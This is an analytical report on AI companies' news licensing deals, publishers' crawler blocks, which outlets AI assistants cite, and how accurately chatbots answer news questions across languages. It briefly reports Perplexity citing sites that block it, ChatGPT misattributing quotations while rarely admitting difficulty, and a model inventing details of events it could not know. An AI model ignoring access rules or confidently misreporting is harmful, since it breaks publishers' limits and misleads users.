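Jia and colleagues found no public price for 57 of their 73 deals. Many contracts are entirely secret. In March 2024, Thomson Reuters chief executive Steve Hasker said the company had sold Reuters news to "a number" of AI companies for training, but he named none of them. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, guesses there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean thousands of deals, but nobody can check the guess, and it covers more than news.

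The most important detail missing from the announcements is whether AI companies can train on the licensed articles. A deal may still allow training even if its announcement doesn't mention it. When Digiday asked OpenAI whether its deals had changed, a spokesperson said the company had a direct feed of its partners' articles for summaries and links, and added that "post training", the further training a model receives after its initial training, improves the accuracy of answers related to a publisher's content. This could mean that OpenAI trains on articles from partners whose announcements mention only displaying them, or it could refer to older contracts that allow training. The *Guardian*, whose announcement resembles the *Washington Post*'s, declined to discuss its terms.

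The difference matters when a contract ends, because an assistant that only looks up a publisher's articles may lose them as soon as the feed stops, while a model that trained on them can still state some of their facts. Some early deals are now old enough to expire. Future, a British magazine publisher, signed with OpenAI in December 2024 and renewed two years later, according to the press release *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026). If Future had let the contract lapse, readers could not have known which of its facts ChatGPT could still state.

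## Whether blocks and deals decide which outlets get cited

A block or deal affects readers only if it changes which pages an assistant uses. Researchers usually test this by counting citations, the links an assistant attaches to its answers. Citations reflect what a system retrieved and are very weak evidence of where its trained knowledge came from. They are also a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports no significant relationship between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they were right.

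A block clearly stops AI companies that obey it from citing the publisher. The effect of deals is harder to measure, because AI companies mostly pay publishers that assistants would probably cite anyway.

### One hundred British news queries

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) summarises the audit behind the think tank's warning about winners and losers. In October and November 2025, IPPR had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 news queries on topics from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR put the queries to four tools with personalisation turned off and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. According to Tobitt, IPPR counted only links in the text of an answer, because the tool may not have used links listed at the end to write it.

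| Tool | Most-cited news source | Answers citing that source | Its share of all news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

The BBC's results largely match the controls it had. It blocks OpenAI's crawlers, and publishers could already refuse Gemini, but Google's switch for AI Overviews did not yet exist. The exception is Perplexity, which cited the BBC despite a block. Perplexity told Tobitt's paper that it respects robots.txt but works with outside crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements so that those crawlers respect the file too.

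The sample is small but large enough to show the main contrast. If ChatGPT cited the BBC in none of 100 answers, its true rate on queries like these is probably below 3%. The AI Overviews figure comes from 32 of 61 answers, so the true rate there is probably between about 40% and 65%.

*The Guardian* led on both ChatGPT and Gemini, and its share of news links was higher on Gemini, even though it has a deal with OpenAI and had no known licence with Google at the time. The BBC was missing from both tools but came first on the two others that used it. Its block removed the most popular British news source from ChatGPT and Gemini, which may explain much of *The Guardian*'s lead. ChatGPT cited the *Sun* in 1% of answers, fewer than the *Telegraph* (4%) or GB News (3%), although the *Sun*'s owner, News Corp, has licensed articles to OpenAI since 2024.

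### Where a block works

The largest citation counts come from companies that sell services to raise clients' visibility in AI answers or in the press. These companies benefit when citations look valuable, and the questions they track tend to be about products and brands. Even so, their data can show whether a block keeps an outlet from being cited.

ElBermawy (2026), in *The New Readers*, reports a study by one such company, Goodie, which recorded 31 million citations from 11 AI products between October 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 495,000 went to 37 large news domains. The *New York Times* blocks all 13 major AI user agents that Goodie checked.

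| AI product | Citations of nytimes.com |
|---|---|
| Grok | 37,642 |
| Google AI Overviews | 8,007 |
| Perplexity | 4,303 |
| DeepSeek | 4,214 |
| Google AI Mode | 2,527 |
| Meta AI | 1,755 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 971 |
| Claude | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 |

These totals can't be used to rank the products that do cite the *Times*, because they depend on how many questions Goodie asked each one. The zeros are more informative. By Goodie's percentages, ChatGPT produced about 59,000 of the news citations, and none went to the *Times*, the news site with the most visitors in the study. Grok's owner, xAI, publishes no instructions for blocking its crawler, so the *Times* can't write a rule to block it.

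The newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI could also explain why ChatGPT never cited it. In November 2024, a day after ChatGPT's search feature launched, Alex Mahadevan of the journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked it about local news in Florida. ChatGPT declined to quote the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* "due to ongoing legal proceedings" and gave similar responses about the *Times*. But the lawsuit can't explain why Gemini and Claude also avoided the *Times*, or why the BBC, which hadn't sued OpenAI, disappeared from ChatGPT. All these cases are consistent with AI companies respecting publishers' blocks.

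BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations* concludes the opposite, that blocking "doesn't seem to keep anything out". The disagreement may come from counting different kinds of blocks. A study that groups newspapers blocking only GPTBot, the training crawler, with the *Times* will find many "blocked" sites in ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT still sent the BBC about 118,000 visits in April 2025, up 189% since January, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT referral traffic to publishers’ sites has nearly doubled this year* (2025). By that autumn, IPPR found no ChatGPT citations of the BBC. Either the BBC had extended its block to more of OpenAI's crawlers or OpenAI had begun to apply the block more strictly.

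### The Associated Press puzzle

Goodie's best evidence that deals affect which outlets get cited is the Associated Press, which blocks every OpenAI crawler but still gets 80% of its citations from ChatGPT. ElBermawy says licensed articles reach ChatGPT through the contract, so the block doesn't affect them.

The contract's known terms don't fit this explanation well. *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*, from the marketing firm Foundation, notes that the 2023 training deal had only a two-year term. It ran out in mid-2025, before Goodie began counting, and neither side has announced a renewal. A May 2026 deal covers election results. Neither deal, as announced, supplies the daily news reports that ChatGPT would need for its links.

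The Associated Press's live feed goes to Google's Gemini app instead, but BuzzStream searched about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products and found none from Gemini to the agency. The agency thus seems to be cited more often where its known deal was for training than where its deal was for fresh news.

ElBermawy could still be right that some permission exists. The agency blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers, so if OpenAI respects blocks, an unannounced extension of the contract would explain why ChatGPT still cites it. ChatGPT might also find the pages through another company's search index. The 80% figure can't show which explanation is right, because it would rise if other assistants cited the agency less while ChatGPT cited it as often as before.

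### More citations for each page

OtterlyAI, which monitors AI answers for brands, and PressRanger, which helps companies find journalists to pitch to, made a broader comparison in their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026). They matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher domains. On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI partners averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for those from unlicensed news publishers.

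The average covers only pages that ChatGPT cited at least once. A publisher whose block works completely has no such pages, so it doesn't lower the average for the unlicensed group. The comparison also can't show whether a deal leads ChatGPT to cite more of a publisher's pages.

Much of the 48% probably reflects the publishers' fame. On Microsoft's Copilot, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity received 61% to 85% more citations per page than unlicensed ones, depending on which company they had signed with. There is no reason a newspaper's contract with Amazon would make Copilot cite it more. The companies conclude that Copilot cites large publishers more, and these are also the ones that get deals.

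To separate the two effects, OtterlyAI and PressRanger looked at publishers that had signed only with OpenAI. On ChatGPT, these publishers had 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones, compared with 45% more on the other platforms. If the 45% reflects how much more AI systems in general cite such publishers, then ChatGPT cites them 46% more than that alone would explain (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46). The same calculation gives almost no advantage on Perplexity for publishers that signed only with Perplexity, and none on Google's products for those that signed only with Google.

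This is reasonable evidence that something about OpenAI's partners suits ChatGPT in particular, but the contract may not be the cause. OpenAI could have signed the publishers whose pages its search already used most. The companies also compared licensed publishers with unlicensed ones of similar citation volume and say the ChatGPT effect remained. They describe all their findings as "association, not causation".

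Even if the deals raise citations, they mostly do so for pages other than news. Lists of best products, buying guides, money advice and product reviews received 58.8% of licensed publishers' citations, while dated news articles received 5.1%.

### Success without a deal, and deals without success

BuzzStream found that 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations went to OpenAI partners. It warned against attributing this to the deals, because OpenAI partners owned seven of the ten most-cited news domains in its whole study, which also covered Google's products. BuzzStream counted 17 OpenAI partners in March 2026 and one Google partner. A company that signs most of the famous publishers will often cite its partners even if the deals don't affect which outlets it cites.

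Reuters is the clearest case of success without a known OpenAI deal. It ranked second on ChatGPT in IPPR's audit and second among all news publishers in Goodie's benchmark. Digiday reported that Reuters and *The Guardian* each received about 1.5 million visits from ChatGPT in April 2025, although only *The Guardian* had a known deal. But Reuters' parent company has undisclosed AI deals, and one of them could be with OpenAI.

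That doubt doesn't arise in Canada. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four assistants when no Canadian news organisation had a comparable deal with a major AI company and the big publishers were suing. The assistants still linked to at least one Canadian news site in 52% of answers about 140 recent Canadian articles. Few licensed outlets would have covered those stories, so the assistants had few alternatives to link to.

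Some publishers with licensing deals get very few citations. Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI covers both Business Insider and Politico, so the contract can't explain any difference between them. Business Insider ranked third in Goodie's benchmark, while Politico's share rounded to zero. Foundation found the same contrast on 4 November 2026 in data from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, which listed 61,204 ChatGPT citations for Business Insider and 22 for Politico. The Politico count may be wrong, since Ahrefs listed more cited pages (31) than citations. *La Repubblica* had 11,663 citations, although its former owner said in November 2024 that its OpenAI deal had not started, and nobody has since confirmed that it did.

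Audience size doesn't explain the ranking either. Fox News is among the three most-visited sites in Goodie's study but accounts for 0.12% of news citations. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared visits with citations by five AI systems and found that the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets were closer to one another than to the traffic rankings. The typical correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, and their shared link with traffic would account for only about 0.26. These systems belong to different companies with different partners, so contracts can't easily explain why they tend to cite the same outlets.

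How well a page fits the search may be a better explanation. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) draws on 90 days of answers and a replay of the systems' searches. Every page that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its own search results, and pages whose titles and paragraphs matched the question did better. A deal would therefore have to work mainly by getting articles into those results. Business Insider's guides may match the commercial questions in these datasets better than Politico's reports on legislation do.

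### The same outlets on different tools

Comparing one outlet across several tools can hold its fame constant. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) provides data for this comparison, with 366,087 citations from AI Search Arena, a site where people put their own questions to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. The data cover 12 models from March to May 2025. The table gives each outlet's share of the news citations by each company's models. For an outlet outside the top 20, the upper limit is the twentieth outlet's share.

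| Outlet | OpenAI deal at the time | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | None known | 22.8% | 0.9% or less | 1.5% |
| Associated Press | Archive for training | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| *Financial Times* | Yes | 7.0% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| Axios | Yes | 6.7% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| *Time* | Yes | 3.9% | 0.9% or less | 0.8% or less |
| BBC | None | 0.8% | 0.9% or less | 3.2% |
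| *New York Times* | None, suing | 0.4% or less | 0.9% or less | 1.7% |

OpenAI's partners did much better on OpenAI's models than on Google's or Perplexity's. Eleven of the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most had OpenAI deals, and together they received 39% of those models' news citations. Only two of the same partners reached Google's top 20, and three reached Perplexity's. General fame can't explain the difference, because an outlet such as the *Financial Times* is equally famous whichever tool someone uses.

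But the same pattern is stronger for Reuters than for any partner. OpenAI's models evidently favored particular outlets with or without a public contract. Yang says the data can't identify the cause, since the choice of sources could come from the model, the search system or both.

A German study comes closer to a controlled comparison because it keeps both the AI company and the outlets the same. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API, which other programs use. They collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Axel Springer's *Welt* and *Bild* supplied about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. *Welt* was the top source on the website but ranked 61st in the API.

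The website favoured well-known outlets in general, so some of this gap would exist without a contract. Public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high on the website (34.6%) as through the API (12.2%), while Axel Springer's was more than six times as high. Axel Springer's extra advantage is what one would expect if its deal applied to ChatGPT's website but not to the API. However, OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, and the website and the API may also search differently.

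Deals may affect how an answer displays links more than which links it contains. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) cites TollBit figures showing that ChatGPT users were almost seven times as likely to click through to publishers with OpenAI deals. Buttle attributes this to the large feature boxes that ChatGPT shows for some licensed articles. Well-known publishers may also attract more clicks, but a bigger box could bring a publisher many more readers even if it was cited no more often.

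When OpenAI launched search in 2024, its employee Adam Fry said that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority". Mahadevan's test that week seemed to contradict this, with only 32 of his first 100 links coming from sources without a deal, but it was one journalist's set of searches on a new product. By June 2026, OpenAI's partners received 22.8% of ChatGPT's news citations in OtterlyAI's data, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Mahadevan also counted campaign websites, blogs and Wikipedia.

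### What a before-and-after test would need

The most direct test would apply the method that Zhao and Berman used for blocks to the start of a deal. Researchers would ask ChatGPT a fixed set of questions every week for some months before and after, and use similar publishers whose contracts didn't change as the comparison group:

deal effect = (partner's share after ÷ before) ÷ (similar publishers' share after ÷ before)

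If a newspaper went from 1.0% to 1.8% while similar papers went from 1.0% to 1.2%, the estimate would be 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or a 50% increase. The researchers would repeat the calculation on Gemini or Perplexity, where a similar rise would suggest that the newspaper had become more prominent for some other reason.

They would also need the newspaper's robots.txt history. A publisher that signs and lifts its block in the same week could gain citations simply because ChatGPT can read its pages again. The publisher would still benefit from the deal, but the gain wouldn't mean that OpenAI ranks partners above other open sites.

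The comparison group is essential because ChatGPT's use of sources can change abruptly. seoClarity, a search-marketing company, saw ChatGPT's citations fall steeply in March and April 2026 and recover in May. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted from data by the monitoring firm Promptwatch that in August ChatGPT began to make far more use of a search command that limits results to a named website. A publisher that signed a deal in either period could seem to gain or lose from it when ChatGPT's use of sources had changed overall.

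Reddit has had a licensing deal with OpenAI since 2024, reportedly worth $60–70 million according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell 86%, from an average of 3.83% until 7 August 2026 to 0.52% a week later. Its share on Google's AI Overviews fell 11%. Promptwatch, which collected the figures, couldn't rule out a fault in its own data, but if the fall on ChatGPT was real, the deal didn't prevent it even though it was still active.

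No published study appears to have made the full comparison, although several signings would suit it. The *Washington Post* announced its deal with OpenAI on 22 April 2025, in the middle of the period that Yang's data cover (OpenAI, 2025). But the *Post* wasn't among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, so it had at most 0.4% of their news citations, probably too few to compare by week. The owners of the *Times of India* and the *Indian Express* signed with OpenAI on 7 and 8 September 2026. The *Times of India* ranked tenth among the partner titles in Foundation's November figures, but without a count from August, we can't tell whether it gained. Its web domain was already the news source that Google's models cited most in Yang's data, more than a year before the OpenAI deal.

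### How small a share goes to news

Estimates of the share of AI citations that go to news range from under 2% to 40%.

| Source | Share going to news | What counted as news | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodie | 1.3–1.9% | 37 large news domains | Mostly from brand monitoring |
| OtterlyAI and PressRanger | 7.2% | OtterlyAI's own classification of pages | From brand monitoring |
| Yang | 9.0% | 1,795 news domains | Users' own |
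| BuzzStream | About 14% | News publishers' sites | From a citation tracker |
| IPPR | 40% | Journalism outlets | News queries only |

Goodie's figure is lowest largely because Goodie counted only 37 domains as news. A citation of a local paper or trade magazine outside that list raised the total but not the news count. Yang used a much broader list and found nearly 1,800 news domains among the sites the models cited. IPPR's figure is highest because IPPR asked only about news.

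The share of citations that go to news also varies by tool. In OtterlyAI's data, it was 14.0% for Claude, the highest of any platform, and 8.3% for ChatGPT. ElBermawy ranks Claude last among the major assistants, but he ranks them by their share of all the news citations in Goodie's sample, which depends partly on how many answers Goodie collected from each tool.

Reporting on events makes up an even smaller share. If dated articles made up 5.1% of all publishers' news citations, as they did for licensed publishers, they would account for about 0.4% of everything assistants cited in OtterlyAI's data. OtterlyAI identified dated articles by patterns in their web addresses, so the true figure could be higher. For a resident asking whether the swimming pool is closing, IPPR's 40% is more relevant than the lower figures. In that audit, government websites came second with 23% of sources, so an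 assistant that can't use the local paper might cite the council instead.

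## Wrong answers when the original report is missing, by region and language

An assistant that can't use the original report can often find the same fact on another page, and for prominent news in English it usually does. Errors are more common in Hindi and on local details, where the search is more likely to return a page with a different fact or nothing useful. Publishers' blocks may cause some of these failures, but the most detailed study of the problem attributes the Hindi errors mainly to weak search.

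### Six chatbots and the day's news

That study is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University. On 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top 15 stories from each of six regional BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service in its own language, so the stories aren't translations of one English feed. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a detail from a story, such as a figure, a place or the words of a named person.

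Six chatbots answered every question with web search turned on, typically within 24 hours of the story's publication. The events happened after the models' training data ended, so the chatbots had to look up the answers or guess. The table gives the share of questions each chatbot answered correctly. The BBC citation rates come from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by Suzgun and co-author James Zou.

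| Chatbot | Answers citing the BBC | US and Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
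| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% |
| Average | | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% | 88.1% |

Four of the six chatbots scored above 90% overall, and all six did worst in Hindi. The Hindi questions were a sixth of the test but accounted for about 29% of the errors. Only part of this gap comes from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The other five chatbots got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% in the other languages.

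These scores are higher than users should expect, because people who ask about the news don't get five options to choose from. Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options on one day in April 2026. Without them, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, though that figure is based on 25 questions. The chatbots ranked in the same order either way, so the test is better for comparing them than for estimating how often each is right. All six are now well behind the leading models, and no published audit appears to have repeated the comparison across languages with the models released in autumn 2026.

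### How the wrong page leads to the wrong answer

Turning off web search lowered the chatbots' scores on the US and Canada questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still scored 51% to 61%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing, because a model can often use background information about a story to rule out some of the options.

Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough to answer from. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details, which is source substitution. Chatbots rarely found the right page and misread it (3.3%), though they sometimes overrode what they had found with their own reasoning (8.2%) or garbled the format of the answer (9.2%). The three models agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact percentages are rough. But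 failed searches and mismatched pages together make up over 70% of the total, so a lot of errors would have to be misclassified for these not to be the main causes.

On 9 February, the researchers asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave the figure as 7%, but English-language maritime sites commonly put it at 10–12%. GPT-5 substituted the English figure, taking 10% from an industry site, sagarsandesh.in, which it cited. It had neither invented the number nor misread the Hindi question, and a user who followed the link would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

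It is debatable whether GPT-5's answer of 10% was wrong. The question was loosely worded and didn't mention the BBC, and Suzgun and colleagues note that the English figure has a different scope and date. In a similar English case, the BBC reported that 125 million viewers saw the singer Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, a figure it had found in several other outlets, and its answer also gave about 125 million as the average for the whole game. The researchers counted this as an error because it differed from the BBC's report. Some of the "wrong" answers in the study are therefore disagreements between news reports, and the share that would mislead someone is lower than the error rate.

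Other substitutions did more harm. When floods threatened the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, the authorities evacuated around 180,000 people, about 70% of the population, according to BBC Arabic. When asked in Arabic, GPT-5 relied on a Ukrainian news agency and another site that both reported 50,000, which may have been an early count. Since 50,000 wasn't among the options, GPT-5 chose 10,000. A user who asked the question without options would probably have got 50,000, less than a third of the BBC's figure, with two links to support it.

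Substitution also happens within a single language. When asked in Turkish about a ceremony that a provincial governor had attended, GPT-5 cited a Turkish newspaper's site and gave the year as 2023 instead of 2021. In other cases, a chatbot found the right subject but the wrong quantity, such as a country's crude oil imports instead of its total imports.

The two main causes of error need different remedies, which a simple sum makes clear:

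wrong answers = substitutes with a different fact + (failed searches × guess rate)

In an invented example, an assistant can't use the original reports behind 100 local stories. It finds the same fact elsewhere for 60 of them, a different fact for 15 and nothing for 25. If it repeats the 15 mismatched facts and guesses wrongly on half of the 25, it gives about 28 wrong answers. Guessing on only 4% of the 25 would cut that to 16, but 15 of those would be the mismatched facts, which a more cautious model would still repeat because it has a source for them. This suggests why an assistant that rarely guesses may still be unreliable when the original is missing.

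### Blocking or weak search in Hindi

The BBC's restriction on AI crawlers, which it has backed with legal threats, is the most likely reason Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never cited it. But the restriction doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on the Hindi questions, because it also applied to the BBC's other five services. It could explain part of the gap only indirectly, if fewer sites repeat the BBC's stories in Hindi than in French or Arabic, leaving chatbots with fewer substitutes.

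Grok's results suggest that blocking wasn't the main problem. Unlike most of the others, Grok often cited the BBC, with 7.9 to 9.2 citations a day for each of the five services other than Hindi, but only 2.1 a day for Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's operator, xAI, may crawl more permissively. Since Grok could evidently get BBC pages, its difficulty in Hindi was probably in finding the right ones. Its accuracy in Hindi was 86.0%, at least nine points lower than in any other language.

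Comparing scores with and without search supports the same conclusion. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the questions correctly in both English and Hindi. Turning on search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. If GPT-5 were simply bad at Hindi, it should have scored much lower in Hindi than in English even without search.

Suzgun and colleagues favour explanations unrelated to publishers' decisions. Search engines may index fewer pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They may also fail to match different spellings of the same Indian name, or handle Hindi searches less well in general. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions, which suggests that their search systems share a weakness.

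The researchers also found that chatbots often turned to English sources. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for aajtak.in, the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. This is weak evidence of reliance on English, because a site can rank first with 3.1% of citations while dozens of Hindi outlets together supply far more. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together had 5.4% of citations, against 2.2% for RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, yet average accuracy in Russian was almost 90%. English sources probably lead to wrong answers mainly when English-language media have covered a story thinly or with different figures, which may happen more often with Indian local news than with the war in Ukraine.

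Two features of the test probably make the Hindi gap look bigger than it would be for users in India. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also published more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. On education stories alone, the chatbots still did worst in Hindi, so the choice of stories explains only some of the difference.

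Blocks by Indian publishers could also have removed some substitute reports in Hindi, but the study doesn't report how many of these publishers block crawlers. To measure the effect of blocking, researchers would have to ask models questions from inside India about stories that only one Hindi newspaper had covered, then compare the results for newspapers that block crawlers and those that don't. For now, weak search is the better-supported explanation, and blocking may have made the problem somewhat worse.

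### Correct answers without the BBC

The study is also the best evidence that a missing original report often does little harm. Claude never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and scored 85.0%. Almost all their correct answers must have come from other websites, their training data, or lucky guesses among the answer options.

Of the three models that hardly ever cited the BBC, two exceeded 84% accuracy and the third, GPT-4o mini, scored 69.0%. Suzgun and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that all three "exceed 84% accuracy". The low score isn't good evidence that losing the BBC matters, because GPT-4o mini is a weak model and would probably have come last even with full access.

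Comparing Claude with Grok gives a rough idea of where substitutes are hardest to find. On the US and Canada questions, Grok was only 1.2 points ahead, which could easily be chance with 350 questions. It led by 5.4 points in French, 6.6 in Arabic and 7.4 in Russian. These results are consistent with many outlets repeating the BBC's stories in English and fewer doing so in other languages, but they are weak evidence for it because the two companies use different models and search systems. In Hindi, where substitutes ought to be scarce, Grok led by only 4.0 points, perhaps because it found few BBC Hindi pages itself.

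Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score while citing the BBC about a quarter as often as Grok. Its BBC figure may be too low because its citations were redirect links that didn't show which page they led to. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have given it a small advantage.

BBC stories are an easy test of whether chatbots can answer from other outlets' coverage, because the BBC is prominent, other outlets follow it closely, and its top 15 stories on a given day are seldom exclusive. Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse on stories from less prominent outlets. The results support the view that little is lost when one large broadcaster blocks crawlers, but they don't show what happens when many publishers do, or when only one newspaper reported a story.

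### Canadian stories, with and without search

The Canadian audit by Bridgman and Owen, of McGill University, covers a wider range of outlets. In one part, they turned on web search and asked low-cost models from four companies questions about 140 articles published in February 2026 by seven outlets, some free and some behind paywalls. An AI grader judged whether each answer contained the particular events, people and findings in the article or only discussed the general subject.

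| Assistant | Answers with the article's distinctive reporting |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% |
| Claude | 72% |
| Grok | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |

The assistants named the outlet behind the story in only 1% to 16% of their answers, although 28% named some Canadian source. Paywalls made little difference. The assistants covered the distinctive reporting of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, usually because a free version of the story existed elsewhere. When the *Toronto Star* reported that a developer had cancelled a condominium project at Cloverdale Mall, Claude credited the magazine *Toronto Life*, where it had found the facts.

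Most of the answers were partial, and fewer than one in ten reproduced an article closely or word for word. The audit is good evidence that assistants routinely find substitutes for Canadian reporting, but poor evidence of how often those substitutes lead to wrong answers. About half (51%) of the answers that covered the distinctive reporting differed from the article in some way, but an accurate answer drawn from another newspaper could differ too. Two AI graders also agreed with each other only moderately about accuracy.

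French-language articles may be harder to replace. Bridgman and Owen manually tested five of the articles on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Neither chatbot found the article from Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster. They found the one from La Presse Canadienne, a news agency, only through an English version. Two articles are too few to establish a pattern, but the failures resemble those in Hindi, even though French has far more text online than most languages.

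In the other part of the audit, the researchers turned off web search and asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026. When a story predated the end of a model's training data, the model showed at least partial knowledge of it in 74% of answers. Of those answers, 92% gave no source of any kind. The test can't show whether the knowledge came from Canadian newspapers, news agencies or Wikipedia. It also covered only the most prominent national stories, which many outlets had reported.

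Stories published after a model's training data ended show how it responds when it can't know the facts or look them up. OpenAI's low-cost model gave substantive answers about 72% of these stories, and the grader marked 69% of those answers inaccurate, so roughly half of all its responses were inaccurate. When a burst main left Calgary short of water in June 2024, the model described flash floods that had overwhelmed the storm drains. It also said the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in a month when the bank cut them. Claude's low-cost model attempted to answer about only 7% of these stories, and OpenAI's more expensive model attempted 24%.

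These false answers came from a lack of recent training data, not from publishers' blocks. But a model is in much the same position if a block keeps a story out of its training data and its search also fails.

### Whether permission or a deal helped

Assistants have had trouble identifying original reports since they first gained web access, but the problem used to be more visible to users. In autumn 2023, Marina Adami asked ChatGPT for the latest headlines from 24 news brands in five countries, an informal test she describes in the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*. ChatGPT gave full answers for 11 brands. For another 11, it gave a limited answer or none, often explaining that it couldn't reach the site and offering search results or an aggregator instead, so users could see the substitution.

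A year later, ChatGPT rarely gave such warnings. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, took ten quotations from each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT's new search feature where they came from. Some of the publishers had deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and others had no relationship with it. Google or Bing listed the source of every quotation among its top three results. According to the Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT got 153 of the 200 partly or completely wrong and acknowledged difficulty only seven times.

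Blocks can't explain most of those errors. Publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler supplied 40 of the quotations. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it also got 113 of the other 160 wrong, or 71%. It frequently misidentified articles from the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic*, which had deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers. It also rarely recognised quotations from *Mother Jones* or the *Washington Post*, which allowed the search crawler.

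Blocking crawlers did lead to some of the worst substitutes. The *New York Times* had blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers, and when the testers quoted its article about an endangered whale, ChatGPT credited DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole piece. But ChatGPT also cited another site for a quotation from *MIT Technology Review*, which allowed the crawler, though that site had republished the article legitimately.

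OpenAI called the Tow Center's study "an atypical test of our product" and objected that the center had withheld its data. The test was indeed atypical, since few people paste in a quotation and ask who published it. The answers also varied between attempts. ChatGPT first attributed a *Washington Post* article to the *New York Times*, then identified it correctly when the testers repeated the question.

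In February 2025, the Tow Center ran a similar test on eight AI search tools, with 1,600 queries in all. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and never declined to answer.

Access to publishers' sites again did little to prevent errors. None of the 20 publishers blocked Microsoft's Copilot, because it shares a crawler with the Bing search engine, but Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Google's AI crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity's paid version identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. It may have ignored the publishers' rules or found the excerpts on other sites.

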